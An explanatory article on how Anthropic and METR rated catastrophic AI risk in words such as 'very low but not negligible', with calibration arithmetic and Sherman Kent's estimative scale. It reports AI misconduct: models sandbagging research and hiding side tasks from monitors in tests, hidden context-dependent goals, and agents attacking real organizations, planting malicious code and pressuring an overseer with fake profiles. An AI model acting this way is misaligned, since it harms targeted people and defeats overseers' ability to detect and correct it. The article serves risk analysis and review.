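# Verbal ratings of catastrophic AI risk, such as "very low but not negligible": calibration and communication

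## What a verbal risk rating claims

A verbal rating of risk is a word or short phrase, such as "low" or "very low", that places a risk in one of a few ordered classes. AI developers use such ratings for the chance that their models will contribute to a catastrophe, and regulators and safety engineers use them for many other hazards. In a pilot report published in October 2025, Anthropic (2025) rated the contribution of its model Claude Opus 4 to catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". It used the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By August 2026 the company had raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

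A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the danger its models pose, given what they can do, how they tend to behave and the safeguards around them. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, did an external review of the 2025 report and agreed with its rating. Neither the report nor the review gave a number.

Anthropic chose the name "risk report" over "safety case", the usual term in other fields. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) explains that "safety case" implies rigorous methods backed by decades of frequency statistics, which AI safety does not have. The announcement of the report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), adds that the report describes the existing level of risk and does not argue that this risk meets a level fixed in advance. Anthropic's policy at the time, the *Responsible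 Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), referred to keeping risks "below acceptable levels", but rating a risk of catastrophe "very low" does not settle whether it is acceptable.

### Probability, severity and confidence

It is unclear what would make "very low but not negligible" true or false, and a single outcome cannot settle it. If no catastrophe ever follows from Claude Opus 4, that is consistent with a risk of 1 in a million, 1 in 100 or even 1 in 3. If a catastrophe does follow, the rating will look bad, but "not negligible" allowed for that possibility.

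The rating makes more sense as a probability, meaning a degree of belief. This is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly a person expects an event, given the evidence at hand. Someone who gives an event a probability of 1 in 100 would be equally willing to bet on that event or on drawing the only red ball from an urn of 100 balls. For dice or car accidents, the number can come from a long record of frequencies. No comparable record exists for catastrophes from deploying Claude Opus 4, so the belief has to rest on argument and indirect evidence.

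Degrees of belief can still be checked against outcomes, but only across many forecasts. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 10% probability, about one in ten of them happens. A word can be checked this way only after someone has assigned it a number or a range. A word-to-number scale is a table that does this for a set of risk words.

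Severity is how bad the harm would be if it occurred, measured in deaths, for example. Expected harm is the probability of an outcome times its severity, summed over the outcomes if there are several. The distinction between probability and expected harm matters in Anthropic's report, which examines nine pathways by which a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic judged leaks of confidential information the pathway most likely to lead to a significant incident, but expected such a leak to contribute much less to catastrophic outcomes than the more direct pathways. It was not confident about how the nine ranked by expected harm.

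The two halves of the phrase also seem to measure different things. "Very low" describes a probability, while "negligible" means too small to bother about, which depends on the stakes. Most people would ignore a 1 in 10,000 chance of rain, but few would board an aircraft with a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing. Read this way, the phrase contains no contradiction, but the lowest probability it covers depends on what the reader thinks is at stake.

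Anthropic's rating also concerns residual risk, the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards. The company based the rating on the limits of the model's abilities, the apparent absence of consistent dangerous goals, and the monitoring and security in place. It wrote that substantially weakening any of these could raise the risk substantially.

Confidence describes how good the evidence behind a probability is. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both put the chance of heads at one half, but a few more tosses could change only the second person's estimate by much. Anthropic described itself as "reasonably confident" in its overall assessment and "moderately confident" that Opus 4 lacks coherent dangerous goals. Both phrases describe the quality of the evidence rather than the size of the risk.

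Anyone who states a very small probability is also making a strong claim about the reliability of the reasoning behind it. Suppose an argument puts a risk at 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The overall probability is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

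### The parts of a complete risk statement

A complete risk statement specifies the event, the period, the activity or model covered, the baseline for comparison, and the probability. An invented example is "There is between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance that sabotage by model X, as its developer now uses it, will cause more than a million deaths before 2036 that would not have happened without the model." Even readers who think this statement is badly wrong can tell what they disagree with.

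Anthropic's 2025 rating is most specific about which models it covers. It applies to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. It covers only harm that comes largely from the model's own actions, excluding deliberate misuse by people. The analysis focuses on use within Anthropic and major governments.

The event being rated is harder to identify. In the summary, Anthropic rated the risk of "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes", where misaligned means, roughly, contrary to what the developer intended. In the introduction it rated the model's "contribution to catastrophic risk", and in the conclusion the risk of catastrophes that such actions "substantially enabled". These may be different quantities. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model carries out a serious act of sabotage, which would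 raise the chance of a later catastrophe from 10% to 15%. The chance that sabotage occurs and a catastrophe follows is then 0.01 × 0.15, or about 1 in 670, and the amount by which the model raises the chance of catastrophe is 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000. A reader could take Anthropic's wording to mean any of these three probabilities, and the largest is twenty times the smallest.

The rating also leaves open how severe a harm must be to count as "catastrophic." Anthropic noted that none of its nine pathways directly causes mass casualties. Each ends in an intermediate event, such as corrupted safety research or a hidden weakness in the company's code, that could help bring on a disaster later. A footnote in Anthropic's later *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes catastrophic risk as the risk of the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, with existential threats and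 the destabilization of global systems as examples. The footnote uses the "plain meaning" of the term and adopts no statutory threshold. Two readers could therefore accept this description while one pictures ten million deaths and the other pictures human extinction.

The summary specifies no time period for the harm beyond the word "later". Anthropic gathered most of its evidence up to 20 August 2025, but that date does not limit when harm could occur. A weakness that a model plants in 2025 might matter only when a more capable successor finds it. The length of the period greatly affects the probability. A constant risk of 1 in 1,000 a year comes to about 1 in 100 over a decade and nearly 1 in 10 over a century.

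A rating can describe marginal or absolute risk. Anthropic uses "marginal risk" to mean the risk one developer adds to that posed by others, and "absolute risk" to mean the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. If ten companies sell equally dangerous models, withdrawing one model may barely reduce the overall risk, so each company's marginal risk is small even though the absolute risk is large. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the company's newer reports should disclose such cases. In the 2025 summary, Anthropic described "low levels of absolute risk" from several threats, but its overall rating in the introduction was of a "contribution", which suggests marginal risk.

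Anthropic did not give a probability, writing that it did not understand the pathways well enough "to reach a consensus on a precise probabilistic estimate". It did estimate how much some measures might reduce the risk, but without a starting probability, readers can't calculate the risk that would remain. Automated monitoring of most internal use, with the power to step in and stop the model, might cut the risk by more than a factor of ten, and ready-made monitoring for experimental agents might cut it by up to half.

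METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also varies its wording. Its executive summary calls the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 "low", while a later table records agreement that the contribution from deploying Opus 4 is "very low". METR seems to have meant the same thing both times. Ten months later, Anthropic changed its official rating from one of these terms to the other.

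"Very low but not negligible" can describe probabilities that differ by a factor of 10,000. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a billion people. The expected harm is 10 million deaths if "very low" means 1 in 100, and 1,000 deaths if it means 1 in a million. (These are averages over two possible outcomes: most likely nobody dies, but otherwise a billion people do.) Both probabilities are natural readings of "very low", and neither is negligible with a billion lives at stake. A safeguard that cut the risk tenfold would prevent 9 million expected deaths at 1 in 100, and 900 at 1 in a million.

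### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

American intelligence analysts met this problem in 1951. The classic account is Kent (1964), *Words of Estimative Probability*, first published as a classified article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which prepared the US government's most authoritative intelligence judgements. In March 1951 the board issued an estimate on whether the Soviet Union's satellite states would invade Yugoslavia. It concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility".

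A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, probably the estimate's most important reader, asked Kent what odds the board had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The chairman was surprised, because he and his staff had understood the odds to be considerably lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board, who had all worked on the text and agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 at the low end to 80 to 20 at the high end. This perhaps shook Kent more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. It was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and he wondered whether the board had agreed only on wording for the past five months.

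Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Maxwell Foster, set out to repair the vocabulary. Their first attempt began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each. They gave it up, since the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and no reader would have picked them up from the words. Their next attempt started from the numbers and had five classes between certainty and impossibility:

| Probability | Margin, give or take about | Phrase |
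|---|---|---|
| 100% | | Certainty |
| 93% | 6 points | Almost certain |
| 75% | 12 points | Probable |
| 50% | 10 points | Chances about even |
| 30% | 10 points | Probably not |
| 7% | 5 points | Almost certainly not |
| 0% | | Impossibility |

Kent designed the table for questions such as whether an army would march, and it gives little help with catastrophes. Its lowest class runs from about 2% to 12%, with only impossibility below it. Elsewhere, Kent glossed "almost certain" not to happen as a chance of "say five percent or less", a phrase that would cover both 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. He did recognize that low odds can mislead when the stakes are high, noting in a footnote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant. But a writer who follows the table and calls that chance "improbable" will probably sound far more dismissive than intended.

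Kent also had a rule for cases in which no odds are available. When an important event is neither certain nor impossible and the evidence supports nothing more exact, the analyst should call it "possible" without adding a qualifier. "Serious possibility" broke the rule because the adjective implied odds that nobody had agreed on. Anthropic's phrase only partly fits the rule. "Not negligible" means much the same as "possible", while suggesting that the risk deserves attention, but "very low" is a judgement of odds and needs a place on some scale. "Very low" can still be meaningful even though the authors could not agree on a precise estimate, since people can agree that a risk is under 1% and disagree about how far under. But the Yugoslav estimate is a reason not to assume that they agreed even on that.

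Kent's table never became official, and the CIA's later note on his essay says that his efforts to quantify such judgements "did not prevail". Some colleagues pinned the table to their walls, and others laughed at it. The most serious resistance came from those Kent called the "poets", one of whom accused him of using artificial definitions to give language "a bogus precision". Kent regretfully granted them one argument, that there were probably as many poets among the readers as among the writers, and that these readers would miss the exact meaning of a word however carefully the writer had chosen it. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's companion survey of intelligence vocabulary, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement on other expressions.

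## How Anthropic's risk reports reach their ratings

Between October 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic published at least five ratings of the risk from harmful actions by its models. The first three were "very low but not negligible". The April 2026 rating was "very low, but higher than for previous models", and the August rating was "low". The models, the list of pathways and the method all changed over this period, so identically worded ratings were not always reached for the same reasons.

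### The pilot on Claude Opus 4

In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic started from three general claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, it could not reliably cover its tracks during such tasks even when prompted to, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions. For each of the nine pathways, Anthropic then stated how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent values, the company's means of detecting and stopping bad behavior, and features of the pathway itself.

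A model's unreliability is reassuring because many of the pathways require a long plan. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step plan only about 36% of the time, and a model attempting sabotage would also have to hide its failures. Opus 4 made occasional errors in two- and three-digit arithmetic and sometimes invented functions that did not exist in common programming libraries.

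Anthropic ran three tests of the claim about concealment. SHADE-Arena gives a model a harmless main task and a harmful side task, and the model has to complete the side task without getting caught. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. In the second test, it had to do machine-learning research badly on purpose while a weaker model monitored it. It was about as good at this as its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, so it either gave itself away often enough for the monitor to catch it or did the research properly. The third test measured whether it could devise its own strategies against patchy monitoring, and it did extremely poorly in the conditions most like real use.

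Anthropic was not highly confident that these tests had brought out the model's full ability, and thought better prompting might noticeably improve the results. This is a weakness in the argument, because the rating depends on the most the model could do, and a model that fails under one set of conditions might succeed under another.

Anthropic also considered whether deception by Opus 4 could have distorted the evidence, and judged this highly unlikely. One of its arguments was that Opus 4 fits a trend of slow improvement in reliability. For models to have faked this trend, they would have had to change suddenly from truly unreliable to reliable, and gain both the skill and the inclination to fake the errors of earlier models, without anyone noticing.

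These claims gave strong reassurance about pathways that need long, careful, hidden work, but less about harm from a single act, which is probably why the risk was called "not negligible". The introduction uses that phrase, while Anthropic's summary uses "not completely negligible" and the announcement by Bowman and colleagues uses "not fully negligible". The latter two sound closer to a risk that one could ignore. The difference mattered little at the time, because Anthropic had determined that Opus 4 was below the capability threshold at which its policy would have required such a report.

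### The two reports of February 2026

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 ends with the same phrase but supports it with a different argument. Anthropic describes the model as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at a wide range of tasks that would take a human specialist hours, so the argument depends less on the model's unreliability and more on its goals.

The argument again had three main claims. Any model trained by Anthropic's current methods was "relatively unlikely" to have dangerous coherent goals, meaning ones it would pursue consistently across many situations. Anthropic's tests had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. And the model was "very unlikely" to be capable of hiding them from those tests. Anthropic thought no claim was sufficient alone, but together they made the chance of such goals "very low". In support of its safeguards, it also claimed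 that Opus 4.6 had limited capacity to reason without leaving a readable trace and to carry out complex long-term plans.

Part of the evidence came from earlier models. Customers had used Claude Opus 4.5 widely, sometimes for high-stakes work, and Anthropic expected to have seen warning signs if the model had been pursuing its own goals. The company acknowledged that this argument works only when a new model closely resembles one with a track record.

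Anthropic also argued that the tasks on which it trains models by trial and error are too narrow to reward seeking power. It had no precise definition of "narrow", so it gave Opus 4.5 the code for every training environment and asked it to score each from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage power-seeking or broad ambitions. The grader failed to run on a small minority of environments, and none of the others scored above 18. This is one of the few places where Anthropic attached numbers to its judgement, but a score of 18 does not correspond to a particular probability, and the grader was an earlier Claude model.

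Anthropic had also deliberately tried to create misaligned models. Small changes to its normal training did not readily produce a coherent or subtle hidden goal. When researchers used heavy-handed methods to instill one, they needed intensive further training to stop the model from revealing it. Most of these experiments used weaker models than Opus 4.6, so they provide less evidence about it than about its predecessors.

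Anthropic thought its case was "somewhat weaker" against what it called context-dependent misalignment, in which a model adopts a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of situations. It acknowledged that some risk remained, which its safeguards would have to manage. Considering both goals and safeguards, it rated the overall risk of catastrophic sabotage "very low", without the qualifier it used in the introduction and the summary table.

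The list of pathways had shrunk from nine to eight. It no longer included leaks of confidential information, the pathway Anthropic had been least able to rule out in 2025. Anthropic used the same phrase even though the model was more capable and the list was shorter, so a reader who saw only the phrase would not know that anything had changed.

Anthropic's other report that month, the February *Risk Report* (2026), was the first under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and covers all the company's models, including those used only internally. On sabotage, it closely follows the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic took the eight pathways one at a time, graded the factors that reduce the risk on each as weak, moderate or strong, and then rated the threat as a whole in a single phrase. It also rated three other threats.

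| Threat | Main grounds | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | No sign of dangerous coherent goals; monitoring and security | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Automated research and development | Opus 4.6 far from fully automating the work | "Very low" |
| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Filters, user vetting and other safeguards on a knowledgeable model | "Very low but not negligible" |
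| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Opus 4.6 not yet able to help well-resourced groups | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

Surprisingly, Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons highest, even though it judged that the model could not yet provide the help that would make it dangerous. It rated the risk from non-novel weapons lower, although the model already had a high level of knowledge there and much depended on safeguards.

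Severity could explain this, because Anthropic said novel weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19, so even a smaller probability might mean more expected harm. Uncertainty could also explain it, since Anthropic called this threat "inherently uncertain" and may have chosen a higher rating to allow for that. Under either explanation, the ratings reflect more than probability, so readers cannot use the table to rank the four threats by likelihood.

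The summary table gives each threat one verbal rating, although Anthropic committed to assessing both its marginal risk and the absolute risk across the industry. The table does not specify which of the two the rating describes. Just below the table, Anthropic wrote that risks were "low" for each of its four priority threats. "Low" was therefore both the highest rating in the table and a general description of all four threats.

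### What the words and grades mean

The February summary gives no probability range for any of its ratings, and the report's contents list has no entry for a scale. The August report does have a section of definitions. Mowshowitz's commentary on that report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through nine terms from the section, including "pervasive", "severe" and "unmitigated". All nine describe kinds of misalignment or harm, not how large a risk is. Anthropic seems never to have published a scale that matches its verbal ratings to numbers.

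It is just as hard to reconstruct how the graded factors led to the overall phrase. Suppose one pathway has a single strong mitigating factor and another has three weak ones. If a strong factor cuts the risk a hundredfold and a weak one halves it, the first pathway's risk falls far more. If a strong factor cuts the risk only fivefold, the three weak ones reduce it more, by a factor of eight, provided they work independently. The remaining risk also depends on the starting risk, which the grades don't describe. Anthropic's February summary gives no rule for combining these, so the overall phrase was presumably a matter of judgement.

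Anthropic comes closest to defining its ratings in two examples from its description of the sabotage threat. If models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks, and people reviewed all their work closely, the company would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely". If models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, it would consider such sabotage "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and on monitoring. These examples are useful because an outsider can compare a company with them. In February 2026 Anthropic was somewhere between the two, using Opus 4.6 throughout its research and engineering, in some settings without a human operator. But the examples do not show where "very low" becomes "low".

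Anthropic did give an illustrative figure for severity. It prioritized forms of sabotage that could cause "a very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, and in a footnote gave the example of a proportional increase of 50% or more. A 50% increase would turn a 2% chance into 3% and a 20% chance into 30%, so its importance depends on the baseline, which Anthropic did not state.

The lack of a scale became more awkward in April 2026, when Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. It rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", as quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The Institute suggested that part of the increase might come from the model's abilities in autonomous research and engineering, which Anthropic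 said "far exceed" those of earlier models. Adding the comparison was sensible, because "very low" alone would have hidden the increase. But the comparison gave only the direction of the change, not its size, and since "very low" was undefined, the risk could double several times before anyone had to change the rating.

The April rating also covered a different event. Anthropic referred to "significantly harmful outcomes" that the model's actions substantially enabled, whereas the pilot had referred to catastrophic outcomes. If the new wording included less severe harms, "very low" was a stronger claim than before because it covered more outcomes.

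### The August 2026 method

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers events up to 15 July, before the release of Claude Opus 5. Its section on misalignment concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. This section is much more formal than its predecessors. Anthropic renamed the threat from "sabotage" to "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and began by defining what it intended to add up.

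According to Mowshowitz, the method defines risk as the total catastrophic harm that misaligned computations are expected to cause despite safeguards. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for the model. The computation doesn't have to be observable, so scheming would count even if the model's answer was innocent.

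Anthropic then divided naturally arising misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is misalignment the company has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of situations, so tests ought to reveal it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions so narrow that tests could plausibly miss it. The risk from each kind is the probability that it occurs, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of that harm left unmitigated.

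The headings of Anthropic's eight numbered claims give fewer than the nine entries needed to list each factor of each kind separately, because some headings cover two factors at once.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm "low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Presence "very unlikely" | "Somewhat likely" |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm "low" | "Likely" |

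The claims include no rating of how bad pervasive misalignment would be if it existed. Anthropic may have thought this too obvious to rate, since the harm could be enormous, but the formula requires a value for it. In the last column, the claims give the likelihood of mitigation, whereas the formula uses the share of harm that gets through. Preventing 70% of the harm for certain leaves the same expected harm as a 70% chance of preventing all of it. The substitution can therefore be harmless, but a reader still has to guess what "likely" stands for.

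The other claims cover what the table leaves out. Anthropic claimed that its threat modeling was "sufficient", which in effect meant that the eight pathways captured the dangers that matter. It rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as someone corrupting the training data, as "low". Its argument began with the claim that its models were "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning abilities that would let them get around the company's oversight undetected.

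The opening claim, that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", rests on four lines of evidence, each of which Anthropic thought supported only a weaker rating. Experience with earlier models and the current alignment assessment each made such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately adversarial training and a review of the actual training process each made it "somewhat unlikely". Weaker pieces of evidence can together support a stronger conclusion. For example, four independent pieces that each cut the odds threefold would together cut them 81-fold. But these four may not be independent, because a model that was good at concealment could have fooled several of the checks at once. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if its models did have strong covert capabilities. It also put that possibility first in its list of limitations.

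Mowshowitz called the formula an "accounting identity", true by definition but of doubtful use to anyone who can't measure the terms. It has at least one practical advantage over the February method, as his own commentary shows: a critic can dispute particular claims instead of saying only that a single phrase seems too low. He accepted the first four claims, with reservations, and was skeptical about much of the fifth. He rejected the claim that harm from unknown pervasive misalignment was "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, because such misalignment could persist only if Anthropic's checks had already failed. He also rejected the claim about threat modeling. He argued that having an answer for eight dangers one has thought of is little evidence about the ninth, because the eight are not a fair sample of what might go wrong.

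Mowshowitz's more basic objection concerns the division between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. Context-dependent misalignment might appear only when the model is confident that nobody is testing it, or when it has a great deal to gain. Such a model would behave well in nearly every test and badly when it mattered most. Anthropic was less confident in its claim about context-dependent misalignment than in its claim about the pervasive kind, and Mowshowitz thought the arguments for the first claim rested mostly on the company's experience so far.

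Some of the supporting claims, especially those about training, are hard for any outsider to evaluate. METR's external review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

### From "very low" to "low"

In Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic concluded from the claims that the covered risk was "very low", but rated it "low" in August out of caution because it had become more uncertain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

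Several such incidents had become public by the time the report appeared on 14 August. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which its models had attacked real organizations, the earliest in April. The office of US Representative Casar later asked whether Anthropic could affirm that there were no others. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organizations during a test. An earlier letter from Casar's office describes the worst case, in which an agent reportedly tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing it. OpenAI's agents had also hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

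These models were apparently trying to pass a test, so the incidents are not direct evidence of a secret long-term goal. They are more relevant to whether Anthropic would detect misbehavior. As Mowshowitz pointed out, Anthropic did not notice its own three incidents until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Much of the case for a very low risk depends on the assumption that serious misbehavior would have been detected.

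Some invented figures show how much this assumption can matter. Suppose someone puts the chance of a serious hidden problem at 10% before looking at any monitoring results. If monitoring would reveal such a problem 95% of the time, finding nothing reduces the chance to about 1 in 180. If monitoring would reveal it only half the time, finding nothing reduces the chance to about 1 in 19. Someone who learns that monitoring is worse than they thought therefore has reason to raise the probability itself, even though no hidden problem has turned up.

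This makes the distinction between confidence and probability less clear. Suppose that a catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 100,000 if Anthropic's main claims are right and 1 in 1,000 if an important one is wrong. We can weight these two figures by confidence in the claims, as in the earlier example of a possibly flawed argument. With 95% confidence, the overall probability is about 1 in 17,000. If the incidents reduce that confidence to 80%, the overall probability rises to about 1 in 4,800. It more than triples, even though the probability if the claims are right is still 1 in 100,000.

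In August, Anthropic defined risk as an expected value, which should include the chance that its own argument is mistaken. On that definition, "low" is best read as a higher estimate of expected harm, raised because Anthropic was less confident in its claims. But the appeal to caution suggests that the company's best estimate may have remained "very low" and that it chose the next rating up as a safety margin, which is a policy choice. Readers can't tell from "low" alone how much of the change was a revised estimate and how much was margin. Anthropic's February rating for novel weapons, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", at least stated the uncertainty separately from the level of risk.

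The February definition of sabotage included "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations, while the August threat model excluded honest mistakes, according to Mowshowitz. The rating rose even though the threat had become narrower in this respect. He also noticed that Anthropic had rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". If the overall rating includes that risk, it would have had to be at least "low" even without the incidents, because a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. He agreed with the final rating, and thought that uncertainty about the argument would have justified it even if that risk had been rated "very low".

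The rating for automated research also seems to have risen. The February table had "very low", and the August rating appears to be "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal website, states that the rating "stays" at "low", with noticeably less conviction than before. The mistake is easy to make because Anthropic had also called all four February risks "low". The reasons for the new rating include both new facts and poorer measurement. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems and had made the company's AI research significantly faster, though Anthropic did not believe that the pace had doubled. Meanwhile, the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top for the results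 to distinguish a capable model from a far more capable one.

Anthropic revised in hindsight its February rating of the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons, which had been "very low but not negligible". The rating relied partly on classifiers, automatic filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The Next Web reported that a gap in their use had lasted from May 2025 until April 2026 and affected 133 million chats with contractors. Anthropic had not known about the gap when it chose the rating, so the discovery gave it a reason to raise its estimate of the past risk.

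## What outside reviewers can check

Much of the evidence behind Anthropic's ratings is not public, including details of how it trains its models and how well its monitoring works. METR, which has seen some of this evidence, reviewed five of Anthropic's risk assessments between October 2025 and November 2026 and agreed with the overall rating each time. But the ratings apparently have no published probability ranges, so METR could agree with a rating without agreeing with Anthropic on the probability.

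### The 2025 review of the pilot

METR broke the pilot report on Claude Opus 4 into separate claims and gave each three marks. The first, for adequacy of information, reflects how clearly Anthropic explained its evidence and whether a little more information would have settled obvious doubts. The second, for analytical rigor, reflects how well the reasoning supports the claim. The third records whether METR agreed with the claim, based on the report or on evidence from elsewhere, so METR could agree with a claim that Anthropic had argued badly.

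METR agreed that deploying Opus 4 made a "very low" contribution to catastrophic risk. It had at least one significant objection each to the reasoning and the information behind this claim, but marked these objections "non-critical" because they did not much affect the conclusion. It agreed with Anthropic on all nine pathways, but only "mostly" agreed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

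METR's main objection was that a model might not need to write out simple misaligned reasoning. Opus 4 could be doing a lot of this "instinctual" reasoning without it being obvious in Anthropic's tests. METR thought this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, and wrote that the disagreement "slightly reduced our confidence" in the overall conclusion. It is hard to tell how this affected METR's estimate of the risk.

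METR also rejected some of the supporting arguments. Anthropic had cited the model's vulnerability to prompt injection (instructions hidden in text the model reads) as a sign of limited ability. METR thought this was barely any evidence about how reliably the model could do complex work. Anthropic had also argued that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since people give weak models fewer opportunities. METR disagreed, because such a model might pretend to be weak to mislead researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity.

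For this review, METR read the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from the company's alignment tests. It interviewed key employees. It also asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic completed a checklist of assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on, but METR could not publish the answers.

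Anthropic removed small passages from the public version, and METR judged the cuts reasonable. METR considered only two of the removed details material to its assessment: the increase in effective compute from earlier models to Opus 4, and the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. These details helped METR rule out a sudden jump in ability, so the public has to rely on METR for that conclusion.

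METR defined each of its marks for rigor and information, but it did not define "low" or "very low", the terms it used for its own verdict.

### Agreement despite weak arguments

METR reviewed two versions of the February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and reached the same overall conclusion on both. METR (2026) recommended its review of the earlier version, which covers the report as METR first received it.

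In the later of the two, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", this time using Anthropic's exact phrase. But it was "uncertain" about one of the main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests. METR thought the model could recognize many of the test scenarios as artificial, which would make good behavior in them less informative. It also noted some mild misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more.

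METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had given very little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. The main evidence was a small survey of employees, which METR did not trust to catch dangerous new abilities. METR wanted more predictions that could be proved wrong, such as which long tasks the model would fail.

Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for this review, and the answers strengthened some parts of its case and weakened others. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 for the older model's record to be reassuring. After learning privately how the training had changed, METR thought the differences might be too large for that. But METR became less worried about the automated check of Anthropic's training environments. The check had failed to run on 4% of them, but Anthropic staff had looked at these and found nothing that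 seemed worse than the rest.

Anthropic also told METR that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 had probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill at concealment, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

The public version of the report had five redactions. METR considered all of them reasonable, although it thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published what it disclosed in private correspondence.

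METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". An absence of incidents is fairly weak evidence about hidden goals. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of having dangerous goals, and a model with such goals has a 20% chance of causing a major incident within a few weeks. If no incident occurs in that time, the 2% falls only to about 1.6%. A model with a long-term plan would also have reason to wait. The lack of dramatic demonstrations is better evidence about Opus 4.6's abilities, because many users were trying to get as much out of it as they could, and someone would probably have publicized a startling result.

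This evidence did not exist in February, when Anthropic decided to release the model, so METR's agreement in March does not show that the rating was well supported at the time.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research and development, in which Anthropic rated the risk "very low". METR did not think the section adequately supported that rating. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research, and so add to the danger, well before fully automating it.

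Based on the report alone, METR "would likely disagree" that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. METR also had some nonpublic material, part of it from an earlier review, according to its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). A reader who knows only that METR agreed with the rating would not know that it found the report's argument inadequate.

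### The reviews of the August report

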